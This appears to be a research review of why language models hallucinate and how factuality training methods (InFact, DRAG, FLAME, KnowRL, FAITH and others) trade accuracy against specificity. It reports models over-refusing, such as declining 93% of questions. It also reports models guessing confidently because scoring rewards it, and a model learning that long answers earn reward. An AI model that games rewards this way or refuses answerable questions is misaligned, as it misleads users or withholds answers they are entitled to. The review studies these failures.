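In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the way tests are scored is a main reason hallucinations persist. In their account, pretraining produces errors because a model cannot always distinguish false statements from true ones. Later training could teach the model to admit uncertainty, but developers optimise models to do well on tests, and most tests give no credit for "I don't know".

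Suppose two models each know the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions, and a guess on any of the rest has a 10% chance of being right. The model that always guesses scores about 64%, with 360 wrong answers. The model that declines when it doesn't know scores 60%, with no wrong answers. Ranking by accuracy puts the first model ahead, which rewards guessing. Adding more tests for hallucination would leave that incentive in place, so Kalai and colleagues propose changing the scoring of the existing tests that dominate leaderboards.

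*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that reward models that favour confident, detailed answers also encourage language models to invent details. The TruthRL experiments directly support this claim. With the same model and questions, changing the reward for a refusal from −1 to 0 raised refusals from 0.2% to 24.0% and halved the number of wrong answers.

Incentives may explain only part of the problem. Changing how answers are scored cannot teach a model facts, and it reduces errors only as far as the model can tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both a lack of knowledge and the incentive to guess as causes, but do not separate them by experiment. It compares questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model has little chance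 of recalling a right answer in either case, but the honest response differs. The paper presents this comparison as a complement to Kalai and colleagues' argument.

Models have some basis for deciding when to answer. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. But a model trained with TruthRL answered 19.4% of CRAG questions wrongly even though it could decline, so better incentives did not remove the errors it failed to anticipate.

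A stronger reply is that the pressure to guess also comes from users. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found that people may prefer a wrong answer to no answer. Seeing a system decline some questions did not make them think its other answers were more accurate. If users rate a refusal below a wrong answer, then $c<-b$ and the threshold is negative, so a model trained on their preferences should always answer. Rescoring the benchmarks would not change that, and developers would also have to decide when to overrule users' preferences.

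### Reading AA-Omniscience scores

Some newer tests already penalise wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the AI-testing company Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains. Its main score, the Omniscience Index, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for refusing. The index runs from −100 to 100. As in TruthRL, answering raises a model's expected score only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be correct.

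The test also has a hallucination rate, which divides wrong answers by all responses that were not correct:

$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{partly correct}+\text{declined}}$$

It measures how often a model answers wrongly when it fails to give the right answer. This differs from the share of all responses, or of attempted answers, that are wrong. The table applies these measures to results from the studies above, which had no category for partly correct answers.

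| Model and test | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original DeepSeek model, SimpleQA | 1.8% | 88.0% | 10.2% | 90% | −86 |
| Released KnowRL model, SimpleQA | 0.4% | 6.6% | 93.0% | 7% | −6 |
| Original Llama-3.1 8B, CRAG | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 85% | 5 |
| TruthRL, CRAG | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 45% | 37 |
| Original Llama-3.1 8B, GSM8K | 83.0% | 16.3% | 0.7% | 96% | 67 |
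| R-Tuning, GSM8K | 2.4% | 6.4% | 91.3% | 7% | −4 |

The last two rows show that the hallucination rate can be misleading on its own. The model that solved 83% of the maths problems has a rate of 96%, because it rarely declined the few it could not solve, while the model that solved 2.4% has a rate of 7%. The index ranks these two correctly, but it scores the released KnowRL model above the original, which gave more correct answers, because every avoided error counts as a full point.

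MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, has the lowest hallucination rate listed on Artificial Analysis's results page, at 1%. G9v3-3B follows with 12% and G9v3-39A5B with 13%. A rate of 1% means that the model declined or partly answered almost every question it did not get right, which a model can do while knowing very little.

When the test launched in November 2025, the most knowledgeable and the most cautious models were also different. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, while Anthropic's Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates. The leading models scored only slightly above zero on the index, so they gave barely more correct answers than wrong ones.

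None of these scores shows how a developer trained a model. A low hallucination rate could come from preference pairs that include refusals, a reward for declining, supervised examples or an instruction in the prompt. In Cheng and colleagues' study, for example, an instruction alone led Llama-2 to decline more than half of the questions it did not know the answer to.

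## Correct but less specific answers

A model that is unsure of an answer can guess, decline, or answer less specifically. Asked when Albert Einstein was born, a model could correctly answer "on 14 March 1879", "in 1879" or "in the nineteenth century". The year is enough for many readers, but most would learn little from the century.

If every true answer earns the same reward, vague answers have an advantage. A correct date always gives the correct century, but a wrong date can still fall in the correct century. Suppose that a model's exact dates are right 60% of the time and its centuries 99% of the time, and that a developer builds preference pairs from one answer of each kind. If the errors are independent, only one answer will be correct in about 40% of the pairs, and the century will be the chosen answer in more than 98% of those.

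If the labelling model that Chaduvula and colleagues used marks both "1879" and "14 March 1879" as factual, F-DPO's binary labels do not favour the exact date.

Claim counts have the same problem in long answers, since a less specific claim counts as much as a precise one. Chen and colleagues added detail level to the reward in some runs, but this would therefore not encourage a model to give exact dates.

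### Ordered answers in GRANOLA

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, introduced GRANOLA, a way of testing short answers that takes granularity into account. Each question has an ordered list of correct answers, from finest to coarsest. For "Where was Fiona Lewis born?", the list is Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England. A response is accurate if it matches an answer at any level. Its informativeness depends on the finest level $i$ that it matches:

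$$\text{informativeness}=e^{-\lambda(i-1)}$$

A wrong answer scores zero. The constant $\lambda$ sets how quickly the score falls as a correct answer becomes less specific. With $\lambda=0.5$, for example, Westcliff-on-Sea scores 1, Essex 0.61 and England 0.37. If the model declines to answer, the question does not count towards accuracy but scores zero for informativeness.

Yona and colleagues applied this to 12,452 existing questions about people, places and works. Google's PaLM 2-L wrote the coarser answers, using short descriptions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The researchers checked 124 questions by hand and found that all the answers were correct. About 6% of the examples included an uninformative answer, such as "a music label" for a question about which music label represents a singer, and about 9% had answers in the wrong order.

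Models tend to give specific answers even when they don't know the specifics. When asked several times for the birth date of Mark Bils, a professor at the University of Rochester, ChatGPT gave 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958. The correct date is 1 December 1958, so all three answers got only the year right.

Yona and colleagues' remedy, Decoding with Response Aggregation (DRAG), uses this agreement without any training. The model answers the same question several times, and a language model then writes the most specific answer consistent with all the responses, or "I don't know" if they have nothing meaningful in common.

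For PaLM 2-M, a smaller version of the Google model, DRAG and prompts that told the model to decline when unsure both lowered the share of wrong answers from 50% to between 35% and 37%. With the prompts, the model declined up to 20% of the questions, and only about 5% of its responses were correct but coarse. With DRAG, it declined 7% of the questions, and about 20% of its responses were correct but coarse.

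DRAG also changed the results for obscure subjects. Accuracy on the most specific answers fell steeply as subjects became less well known, but accuracy fell much less when answers at any level of detail counted as correct. This suggests that models often know something general about obscure subjects. However, general answers are also easier to guess. A model could guess that somebody with a Russian-sounding name was born in Russia without knowing anything else about them.

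### InFact's training and reward

Yona and colleagues suggested using DRAG as a reward for fine-tuning. In *InFact*, Cohen, Biswas and de Melo (2025) instead trained models directly on ordered lists of correct answers, so that the models would give the most specific answer they could get right. A model may answer that Barack Obama was born in the United States, even though it could correctly answer Honolulu, because the country appears with his name more often in its training text.

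Their training data has 3,000 questions. A third come from GRANOLA's dataset and the rest from two collections of questions with several correct answers, such as which awards Obama has received. For those, the finest level is the complete list and the coarsest is any single correct item. The questions average 8.9 levels.

In the first stage, structure tuning, the model answers each question and then trains on a target that depends on its answer:

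- If the answer is correct but not at the finest level, the target is a random answer from the next finer level.
- If the answer is already at the finest level, there is no training on that question.
- If the answer is wrong, the target is "I don't know".

The second stage, informativeness alignment, scores answers with a reward. If level 1 is the finest, the reward for an answer is

$$R=\begin{cases}1/\sqrt{j}, & \text{if it is correct at level } j\\[2pt] 0, & \text{if the model declines}\\[2pt] -1, & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

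Cohen and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an on-policy reinforcement learning method, to train the model to maximise this reward. They also used the reward to rank answers for DPO, with the higher-scoring answer as the chosen one, but they do not explain how they built the pairs.

If the model's answer at level $j$ has probability $p_j$ of being right, its expected reward is

$$\frac{p_j}{\sqrt{j}}-(1-p_j)$$

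The table applies this to Einstein's birth for two models, one unsure of the date and one fairly sure of it.

| Answer | Reward if correct | Unsure model: chance of being right | Unsure model: expected reward | Sure model: chance of being right | Sure model: expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 1879 | 1.00 | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 1879 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
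| Nineteenth century | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.58 |

A model that is unsure of the date does best by giving the century, while a model that is sure does best by giving the exact date. A reward of 1 for any correct answer would favour the century in both cases.

InFact's reward still favours coarse answers. An exact date has a higher expected reward than a year only if its chance of being right is at least 85% of the year's. The penalty for wrong answers causes much of this bias. If wrong answers scored zero, the unsure model's expected reward would be 0.40 for the date, 0.57 for the year and 0.55 for the century, so the year would be best.

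The reward also depends only on an answer's position in the list. Moving from a day to a year lowers the reward as much as moving from a town to its county, regardless of how much each change matters to the reader. The reward changes very little between coarse levels, from 0.35 at level 8 to 0.33 at level 9, so a model gains little by adding one more item to a short list.

Structure tuning, by contrast, trains a model to give more specific answers. A model that correctly answers "1879" is trained on a more detailed answer whether or not it knows the detail. Evidence on unfamiliar facts suggests that this can teach a model to guess details. The second stage penalises wrong guesses, which may limit the harm.

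### InFact's results

The table gives results on GRANOLA questions, in percent. The versions trained with InFact used DPO in the second stage. "Fine-tuned" means the researchers simply trained the model to give the most informative answer to each question.

| Model | Original: accuracy / informativeness | Fine-tuned: accuracy / informativeness | InFact: accuracy / informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
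| Llama-3.2-1B | 45.1 / 37.5 | 51.1 / 45.2 | 56.7 / 51.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 51.3 / 42.9 | 57.2 / 50.3 | 62.6 / 56.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.1 / 53.4 | 71.5 / 58.0 | 74.8 / 64.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.9 / 53.9 | 62.5 / 61.3 | 72.5 / 64.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.5 / 51.7 | 56.4 / 55.5 | 68.8 / 60.7 |

Both scores rose for every model, and InFact did better than simple fine-tuning. A prompt produced part of the gain. When Cohen and colleagues told the original Llama-3.1-8B to be as informative as possible and to decline to answer if it didn't know, its accuracy rose to 71.2% and its informativeness to 56.8%.

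A model can raise its informativeness score by giving more correct answers as well as by giving more specific ones. Dividing informativeness by accuracy gives a rough average score per correct answer. For Llama-3.2-1B, this average rose from 0.83 to 0.92, so its correct answers probably became more specific. For Llama-3.1-8B, it fell slightly, from 0.87 to 0.86, and it also fell for Mistral and Qwen. If the trained models declined more questions, their averages may be too low, because declining lowers informativeness but not accuracy.

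With informativeness alignment alone, Llama-3.1-8B scored 64.5% on accuracy and 61.1% on informativeness, or about 0.95 per correct answer. With structure tuning alone, it scored 64.8% and 57.4%, or about 0.89 per correct answer. Informativeness alignment, the DPO stage, therefore seems to have done more to make answers specific, though using both stages together raised accuracy much further.

InFact also led to longer lists. On QAMPARI, whose questions have several answers, Llama-3.1-8B named 17.4% of the correct items, up from 8.9%. The share of its named items that were correct barely changed, at 22.7% compared with 22.4%.

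The results were less favourable on ordinary questions. In the next table, precision is accuracy on attempted questions and recall is overall accuracy. The original model counts as answering every question, so its two scores are equal. The share of declined questions can be calculated from the other figures.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Original: precision and recall | InFact: precision | InFact: recall | InFact: declined |
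|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 53.5% | 70.1% | 47.2% | 33% |
| PopQA | 38.5% | 65.5% | 35.9% | 45% |
| TruthfulQA | 34.9% | 59.4% | 26.2% | 56% |
| Natural Questions | 28.9% | 61.7% | 21.5% | 65% |
| PIQA | 80.2% | 86.9% | 75.1% | 14% |

Precision rose and recall fell on all five tests. On Natural Questions, the share of wrong answers dropped from 71% to about 13%, but the model also gave a quarter fewer correct answers. These tests clearly show a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness, of the kind that training on refusals also produces. Cohen and colleagues, however, describe such losses of correct answers as minor and say that accuracy and informativeness improved without a trade-off.

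PPO and DPO gave similar results on Llama-3.2-1B, the only model on which Cohen and colleagues compared them. However, one of the PPO scores must be wrong. They report 52.4% informativeness and 52.1% accuracy, but informativeness cannot exceed accuracy because no answer can score more than 1 for informativeness.

Some of the trained models' answers were also longer. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 errors. In 84% of cases, the original model had also made a mistake on the same question. In another 13%, the trained model's answer was much longer than the original model's. They suspect that the model had learned to treat long answers as informative.

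### Learning from the model's own agreement

DRAG needs several responses to every question, and InFact needs ordered lists of correct answers. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, trained models to choose the right granularity in a single response, using mostly their own answers. Their main method is supervised fine-tuning, not preference optimisation. It has four steps:

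1. The model answers each question 20 times.
2. A program finds the finest value that at least 16 of the answers support. If the answers give different days in 1879, this value may be the year.
3. The model's answers are rewritten to state only this value. If no value has enough support, the target becomes "I don't know".
4. The model trains on the resulting answers.

The questions ask when and where 1,640 well-known people were born and died. Ellinger and Groh added 69 to 85 examples per model from GRANOLA's dataset, on subjects such as who founded a company. For these, the target was the most specific correct answer that the model rated as more likely than 20 wrong ones, provided that every less specific correct answer also passed this test.

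For dates and places, the model trains only on details that its own answers already agree on, which avoids the main risk of structure tuning. But those details can be false. Gemma 4 31B, the largest model in the study, gave 1898 as the chemist Harold Urey's birth year in all 20 of its answers, and still gave 1898 after training. The correct year is 1893.

Ellinger and Groh scored answers by how much uncertainty they remove. For an answer at level $\ell$, the information gain is

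$$G(\ell)=\frac{\log(\Omega_{\text{prior}}/\Omega(\ell))}{\log(\Omega_{\text{prior}}/\Omega^\star)}$$

$\Omega_{\text{prior}}$ is the range of possibilities before the answer, $\Omega(\ell)$ is the range that remains after it, and $\Omega^\star$ is the range that remains after the most specific answer. For dates, the starting range is 1,000 years. Naming the century leaves 100 years and gives a score $G(\ell)$ of 0.18, while naming the year scores 0.54, the month 0.73 and the day 1. For places, the possibilities are the cities in the dataset. Naming the continent scores 0.18, the country 0.51, the region 0.80 and the city 1. The utility is $G(\ell)$ for a correct answer, 0 if the model declines to answer and −1 for a wrong answer.

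In the Einstein example, this measure favours the year, while InFact's reward favours the century. The unsure model's chances of being correct are 0.40 for the exact date, 0.80 for the year and 0.95 for the century, which give expected scores of −0.20, 0.23 and 0.12. The century does worse here because a correct century scores only 0.18, compared with 0.58 under InFact.

### Was training better than making every answer coarser?

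A model could reduce its errors by always giving only the year, so Ellinger and Groh compared training against a baseline with a fixed limit on detail. For this baseline, they took the original model's answers and reduced any that were more detailed to a single level, such as the year or the country. They chose the level that gave the highest utility on the test questions, which gave the baseline an advantage. The table shows average utility multiplied by 100.

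| Model and question type | Original | Best fixed limit | DRAG | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B, dates | −73.5 | 3.4 | −35.8 | 3.5 |
| LFM2.5-1.2B, places | −34.1 | −7.8 | −34.7 | 9.5 |
| Ministral 3 3B, dates | −23.8 | 15.0 | −32.6 | 29.6 |
| Ministral 3 3B, places | −12.0 | −4.0 | 16.6 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, dates | 20.0 | 29.3 | 36.1 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, places | −19.3 | −7.8 | 18.0 | 12.5 |
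| Gemma 4 31B, dates | −2.6 | 29.9 | 20.0 | 15.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B, places | 19.2 | 19.2 | 19.7 | 16.5 |

The three smaller models improved on both date and place questions and scored above the best fixed limit each time. The advantage was statistically clear in only three of the six comparisons: Ministral on dates, and LFM and Qwen on places. LFM's advantage on dates was 0.1.

Training raised Gemma's utility on dates, but a fixed limit at the year did much better. On places, training lowered its utility slightly, though the drop could be due to chance. Telling the original Gemma to give the most specific answer it was confident in raised its score on places to 33.0, higher than any method in the table.

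The fixed limit and the fine-tuned LFM had almost the same utility, although the fixed limit was far more accurate. Reducing LFM's dates to the century raised their accuracy from 13.8% to 87.1%, compared with 56.0% for the fine-tuned LFM, but most of the extra correct answers gave little more information than "in the twentieth century".

Much of the benefit from training also depends on the penalty for errors. Ellinger and Groh recalculated the scores with wrong answers counting as zero, so that the scores measured only correct information. On dates, three models still improved, but Qwen's score fell from 59.0 to 57.0. On places, all four models' scores fell, with Ministral's dropping from 43.9 to 11.1. The trained models therefore gave less correct information about places, and the smaller ones scored higher on utility there only because they made far fewer errors.

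Ellinger and Groh tested whether the behaviour carried over to other subjects, using 2,654 GRANOLA questions about authors, spouses, owners and record labels, none of which had appeared in training. Accuracy rose for all four models. They then compared each answer given after training with the original one, ranking correct answers above refusals and refusals above wrong answers. If both answers were correct, the more specific one ranked higher.

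| Model | Accuracy: original | Accuracy: fine-tuned | Original answer preferred | Fine-tuned answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 6.8% | 38.3% | 3.8% | 45.8% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 11.6% | 36.3% | 5.8% | 31.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.3% | 52.8% | 12.2% | 39.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 25.4% | 36.2% | 46.6% | 14.1% |

The trained Gemma model did worse than the original in this comparison, despite its higher accuracy, because the original had often declined to answer. In 916 of the 1,103 cases where the original answer was better, the trained model had replaced a refusal with a wrong answer.

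Some of the new correct answers gave almost no information. Ellinger and Groh compared the models' answers with stock replies that are always true, such as "was written by an author". After training, Qwen answered 52.8% of the questions correctly, but only 32.8% of its answers were both correct and more specific than the stock reply. For every model, trained or not, the stock reply won the comparison more often than it lost.

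However, the trained models were more likely to give coarser answers when the original model had been less confident. This held for all four models on all three sets of questions outside the original topics. For Qwen on GRANOLA questions, the odds of a coarser answer were about 11 times as high at low confidence as at high confidence, but for LFM on SimpleQA they were only 1.3 times as high.

Ellinger and Groh did not test DPO, but their closest experiment replaced fine-tuning with a contrastive loss, which trains a model to separate better outputs from worse ones. They tried it only on LFM, where it did much worse than the best supervised version. Its utility on development questions was −47.0 for dates and −27.2 for places, compared with 8.3 and −0.1. Combining the two losses helped but never beat supervised training alone. This is only weak evidence about DPO, which uses a different loss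 and a reference model.

### Making claims coarser after writing

Specificity is harder to control in long answers, which contain many claims with different levels of certainty. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) edit the model's answers and leave the model itself unchanged. Their example is Google's Bard chatbot, which said in 2023 that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. Removing "very first" would have made the claim true and kept most of its content.

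Selective Abstraction splits an answer into claims and has the model rate its confidence in each. For every claim rated below a chosen threshold, the model writes a series of less specific versions and rates its confidence in those too. The method keeps the most specific version above the threshold, or drops the claim if none qualifies. The model then combines the remaining claims into a new text.

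To measure what an answer loses, Goren and colleagues estimate how far each claim narrows down the possible subjects:

$$I(c)=1-\frac{\log|\mathcal{E}_c|}{\log|\mathcal{E}|}$$

$\mathcal{E}$ is the set of all things of the same type as the subject, such as all people, and $\mathcal{E}_c$ is the subset for which the claim would be true. Wikidata lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39, "born in England" scores 0.28, and "is a person" scores zero.

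The total score falls when claims become less specific, even if the number of claims stays the same. An answer with ten supported claims as specific as "born in London" has a total score of 3.9, compared with 2.8 for ten claims like "born in England". Both answers have a detail level of ten. However, the score does not reflect what readers want to know, since an unusual but unimportant fact can score highly.

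Goren and colleagues tested five models on 183 biographies and 76 LongFact prompts. As the confidence threshold rises, answers contain fewer errors but also less information. The researchers summarised this trade-off by the area under the curve of error rate against the share of information kept, where a smaller area is better. Making uncertain claims less specific, instead of deleting them, reduced this area by 21% on biographies and 13% on LongFact, averaged over the models. The largest reduction was 36%, for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on biographies.

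Selective Abstraction had a smaller advantage over a simpler method in which the model revised each uncertain claim freely, without an ordered series of alternatives, reducing the area by only 7% on biographies and 8% on LongFact. Its advantage was larger over telling the model to match its detail to its certainty while writing. For the same amount of information, its error rate was 12 percentage points lower on biographies and 10 points lower on LongFact. Compared with DRAG, its error rate was 16 points lower on biographies and 26 points lower on LongFact.

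Editing has some practical advantages over training. It works on models whose parameters the developer cannot change, and the same model can use a strict threshold for medical questions and a looser one for casual ones. Training fixed the standard for Ellinger and Groh's models at 16 answers in 20. But Selective Abstraction adds several steps to every answer, while a trained model writes only one response. Both approaches fail when a model is confidently wrong.

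No experiment here compares Selective Abstraction with a trained model. The closest is Ellinger and Groh's comparison of DRAG with fine-tuning on short answers. DRAG did better on places for three of the four models, and fine-tuning did better on dates for three of the four, though the difference for Qwen was too small to be conclusive. DRAG used 20 responses per question and a further step to combine them.

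### Specificity after ordinary factuality training

Little is known about whether ordinary DPO for factuality makes correct claims less specific. Studies of FactTune, FLAME, Mask-DPO and ACPO measure accuracy by counting claims or sentences. Amatya and colleagues, who compared five methods, also measured F1@K and refusals. None of these measures would fall if a model began giving the correct century instead of an exact date.

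Some answers in the studies by Kang and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues became vaguer after reinforcement learning, but a few examples do not show how common the change is.

Liu and colleagues measured specific details after training with DetailDPO, but their models could read the correct details in supplied documents. Their results therefore provide little evidence about a model that answers from memory and is trained on pairs ranked by precision.

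A model trained with DPO may not become much vaguer if its training answers are rarely vague. DPO can only favour coarse answers that appear in its preference pairs, and with ordinary decoding only about 5% of PaLM 2's answers to GRANOLA questions were correct but coarse. Long answers may contain more coarse statements. On-policy training is riskier because if a model's coarse answers earn a higher reward, it produces more of them for the next round of training.

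Researchers could test this by applying Goren and colleagues' information measure to the supported claims in a model's biographies before and after DPO, and comparing the average score per claim. If the average fell while the number of supported claims stayed the same, the model would have become less specific without any change in its detail level.

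## Whether the gains hold up in independent tests

Most of the gains described so far come from tests run by the methods' own developers, who chose the base model, the questions and the checker. The gains may depend on those choices. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent reproduction of five factuality methods: FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, FAITH and Chen and colleagues' method, which they call FactGRPO. FLAME and FactAlign train offline, with DPO and KTO respectively, and the other three use on-policy reinforcement learning.

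Amatya and colleagues first rebuilt each of the five methods in the set-up its paper describes, then applied each one to the same base model and compared the results on the same tests. No method fully matched its published results, and on the shared tests none substantially improved on the base model.

### FLAME, FactAlign and FactGRPO in their original set-ups

Lin and colleagues did not release FLAME's code, so Amatya and colleagues rebuilt the training data and retrained all four versions of Llama-2 70B. They substituted other reward models for the unreleased ones and used a newer GPT-4 model as the AlpacaEval judge because OpenAI had retired the original. The win rates in the table compare each model with the one trained using only ordinary stages.

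| Llama-2 70B | Biographies: precision, published | Biographies: precision, reproduced | Win rate, published | Win rate, reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 44.7% | 53.9% | 27.1% | 26.1% |
| Ordinary SFT and DPO | 42.3% | 51.6% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Factual SFT | 49.5% | 54.6% | 29.1% | 19.3% |
| FLAME | 47.9% | 54.2% | 51.2% | 37.7% |

FLAME's biographies were again more accurate than those of the ordinarily trained model, but by 2.6 points instead of 5.6. FLAME led by 2.5 points on Alpaca Fact and had no advantage on FAVA. Most of its gain on biographies came from losing less precision during DPO. Ordinary DPO lowered precision by 2.3 points and factual DPO by 0.4, and FLAME finished only 0.3 points above the ordinary SFT model.

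The reproduction did not support the published claim that this accuracy comes without a loss of helpfulness. FLAME won 37.7% of comparisons, or 38.6% after an adjustment for length. The loss began before DPO, since factual SFT had a lower win rate than ordinary SFT. One possible reason is that the reproduction's factual SFT data left out the examples that Lin and colleagues included to teach the model to judge answers. Amatya and colleagues say they cannot isolate the cause because they did only one training run and used a different judge.

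FactAlign's developers released a version of Llama-3 8B trained with their method. Independent researchers scored it and the original model on 190 LongFact prompts.

| Per answer | Llama-3 8B | Released FactAlign model |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 30.5 | 32.4 |
| Unsupported claims | 14.7 | 12.0 |
| Precision | 67.5% | 73.0% |
| F1@100 | 41.5 | 44.1 |

In the study's clearest success, the model made fewer unsupported claims without making fewer supported ones, and F1@100 rose by 2.7 points (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 4.2). Checking the claims against Wikipedia instead of the web gave a similar gain of 3.1 points. The published gain was larger, at 7.3 points, mainly because supported claims had risen by about a fifth, compared with 6% here.

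Retraining did not work as well. When Amatya and colleagues trained Gemma 2B for three rounds on factuality data alone, without the general preference data that FactAlign normally includes, F1@100 fell by 2.6 points. The answers became shorter and contained more claims per word, but unsupported claims grew faster than supported ones. In *FactAlign*, Gemma's score had also fallen slightly without the general data. The description of the released model, *FactAlign-LLaMA-3-8B*, also lists a general preference dataset among its training data. The failed run therefore confirms that FactAlign needs this data but does not test the complete method.

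Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce FactGRPO on a much smaller scale. They ran 400 training steps, about 11% of the published number, and trained only a low-rank adapter (a small set of added parameters), whereas Chen and colleagues had updated the whole model.

| Llama-3.1 8B | Published: before → after | Reproduced: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies: precision | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
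| Biographies: supported claims | 10.3 → 14.8 | 12.1 → 10.9 |
| Alpaca Fact: precision | 60.2% → 79.7% | 61.9% → 64.7% |
| Alpaca Fact: supported claims | 30.7 → 36.9 | 20.0 → 18.1 |

Precision rose a little and detail fell. The average reward rose by only 0.014 over the run, while single batches varied by as much as 0.9, so the model had learned almost nothing from the reward. Amatya and colleagues had predicted a small gain, and they describe the run as a test of a tenth of the training budget, not of the method. They had mistakenly left the relevance judge out of the reward, but a second run that included it gave nearly the same results.

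### How FAITH works and what its reproduction found

In *FAITH*, Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a model to answer short questions with the help of a written note about what it knows. To produce the note, they sample six answers to each training question and sort the results into four "knowledge states", based on whether any answer is correct and whether all six mean the same. If the correct answer is 1955 and the model says 1955 six times, it has the knowledge and is "honest". If it gives both 1955 and 1953, it has the knowledge but is not honest. Six identical wrong answers count as honest but lacking knowledge, and several different wrong answers count as neither.

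These labels are rough. A question counts as known if the model answers it correctly even once, so a question it gets right 10% of the time has a 47% chance of being classed as known. "Honest" only means consistent, and a model can consistently give the same false answer.

Training then has five stages:

1. Train an estimator to predict the knowledge state from the question, which saves sampling six answers each time.
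2. Fine-tune the model on questions with the state in the prompt and the correct short answer as the target.
3. Train a reward model on scored answers.
4. Train the answering model with PPO to raise that reward.
5. Train a further model, the rectifier, to correct answers using passages retrieved from Wikipedia.

The reward for an answer $y$ to a question with state $s$ is

$$R(y,s)=C(y)+U(s)$$

where $C(y)$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $U(s)$ is 2, 1, −1 or −2 depending on the state. Amatya and colleagues describe FAITH as rewarding appropriate refusals, but this formula gives the model no reason to refuse. The state belongs to the question, so $U(s)$ is the same for every answer to it, and a refusal earns exactly as much as a wrong answer.

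Dong and colleagues measure precision as the share of known questions that the model answers correctly. For Llama-3 8B, average precision over three question sets was 61.5% after ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT), 72.3% after SFT with the knowledge state, 73.8% after PPO and 74.3% with the rectifier. Adding the knowledge state to SFT therefore accounted for 10.8 of the 12.8 percentage points gained.

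Amatya and colleagues reproduced the first four stages, running PPO on about 11% of the training questions. PPO raised precision by an average of 0.33 points over four question sets, compared with 1.20 in the original. It clearly helped on two sets, made no difference on one and was slightly harmful on the other. The model almost never refused to answer.

Amatya and colleagues contacted all five teams with questions, but only FAITH's developers had replied. The developers supplied the rectifier's missing training data, too late for the experiments, and confirmed that they had lost its Llama-3 settings.

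### Five methods on the same model

The original papers have no base model or test in common, so their gains cannot be compared directly. Amatya and colleagues therefore trained all five methods on Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had already tuned for chat. They kept each method's data and training procedure, but used adapters and often trained for fewer steps than the original. One of the five was KnowRL, whose released model had declined 93% of SimpleQA questions.

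The short-answer tests used 1,000 SimpleQA questions and 817 TruthfulQA questions, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives the shares of correct, wrong and declined answers, where the wrong share is 100% minus the other two.

| Model | SimpleQA: correct / wrong / declined | TruthfulQA: correct / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.4% / 15.4% / 81.2% | 41.6% / 47.6% / 10.8% |
| FLAME | 3.2% / 11.7% / 85.1% | 42.4% / 46.8% / 10.8% |
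| FactAlign | 3.2% / 15.5% / 81.3% | 43.5% / 45.4% / 11.1% |
| KnowRL | 3.2% / 14.6% / 82.2% | 40.3% / 47.3% / 12.4% |
| FactGRPO | 5.2% / 53.4% / 41.4% | 23.1% / 40.1% / 36.8% |
| FAITH | 4.9% / 95.1% / 0.0% | 17.0% / 80.1% / 2.9% |

No method significantly increased the number of correct answers. FactGRPO gave 18 more correct answers than the base model on SimpleQA, but also 380 more wrong ones. FAITH answered every question and got 951 of the 1,000 wrong. FLAME's accuracy on attempted questions rose from 18.1% to 21.5% because it attempted fewer questions; its correct answers fell from 34 to 32.

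For long answers, the test used 495 biographies and 253 Alpaca Fact prompts. VeriScore checked the claims against web search results. Amatya and colleagues also had a language model mark claims irrelevant to the prompt, which no longer count as supported in the filtered scores. $K$ is 20 for biographies and 19 for Alpaca Fact.

| Model | Biographies: claims / supported | Biographies: precision | Biographies: filtered precision | Biographies: filtered F1@K | Alpaca Fact: claims / supported | Alpaca Fact: precision | Alpaca Fact: filtered F1@K |
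|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 27.6 / 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 0.325 | 29.4 / 19.9 | 61.8% | 0.500 |
| FLAME | 23.5 / 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 0.324 | 26.6 / 18.2 | 62.1% | 0.492 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 / 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 0.326 | 28.1 / 18.1 | 59.8% | 0.478 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 / 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 0.291 | 33.1 / 20.8 | 58.2% | 0.500 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 / 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 0.342 | 25.4 / 17.6 | 62.4% | 0.489 |
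| FAITH | 0.6 / 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 0.036 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 10.1% | 0.012 |

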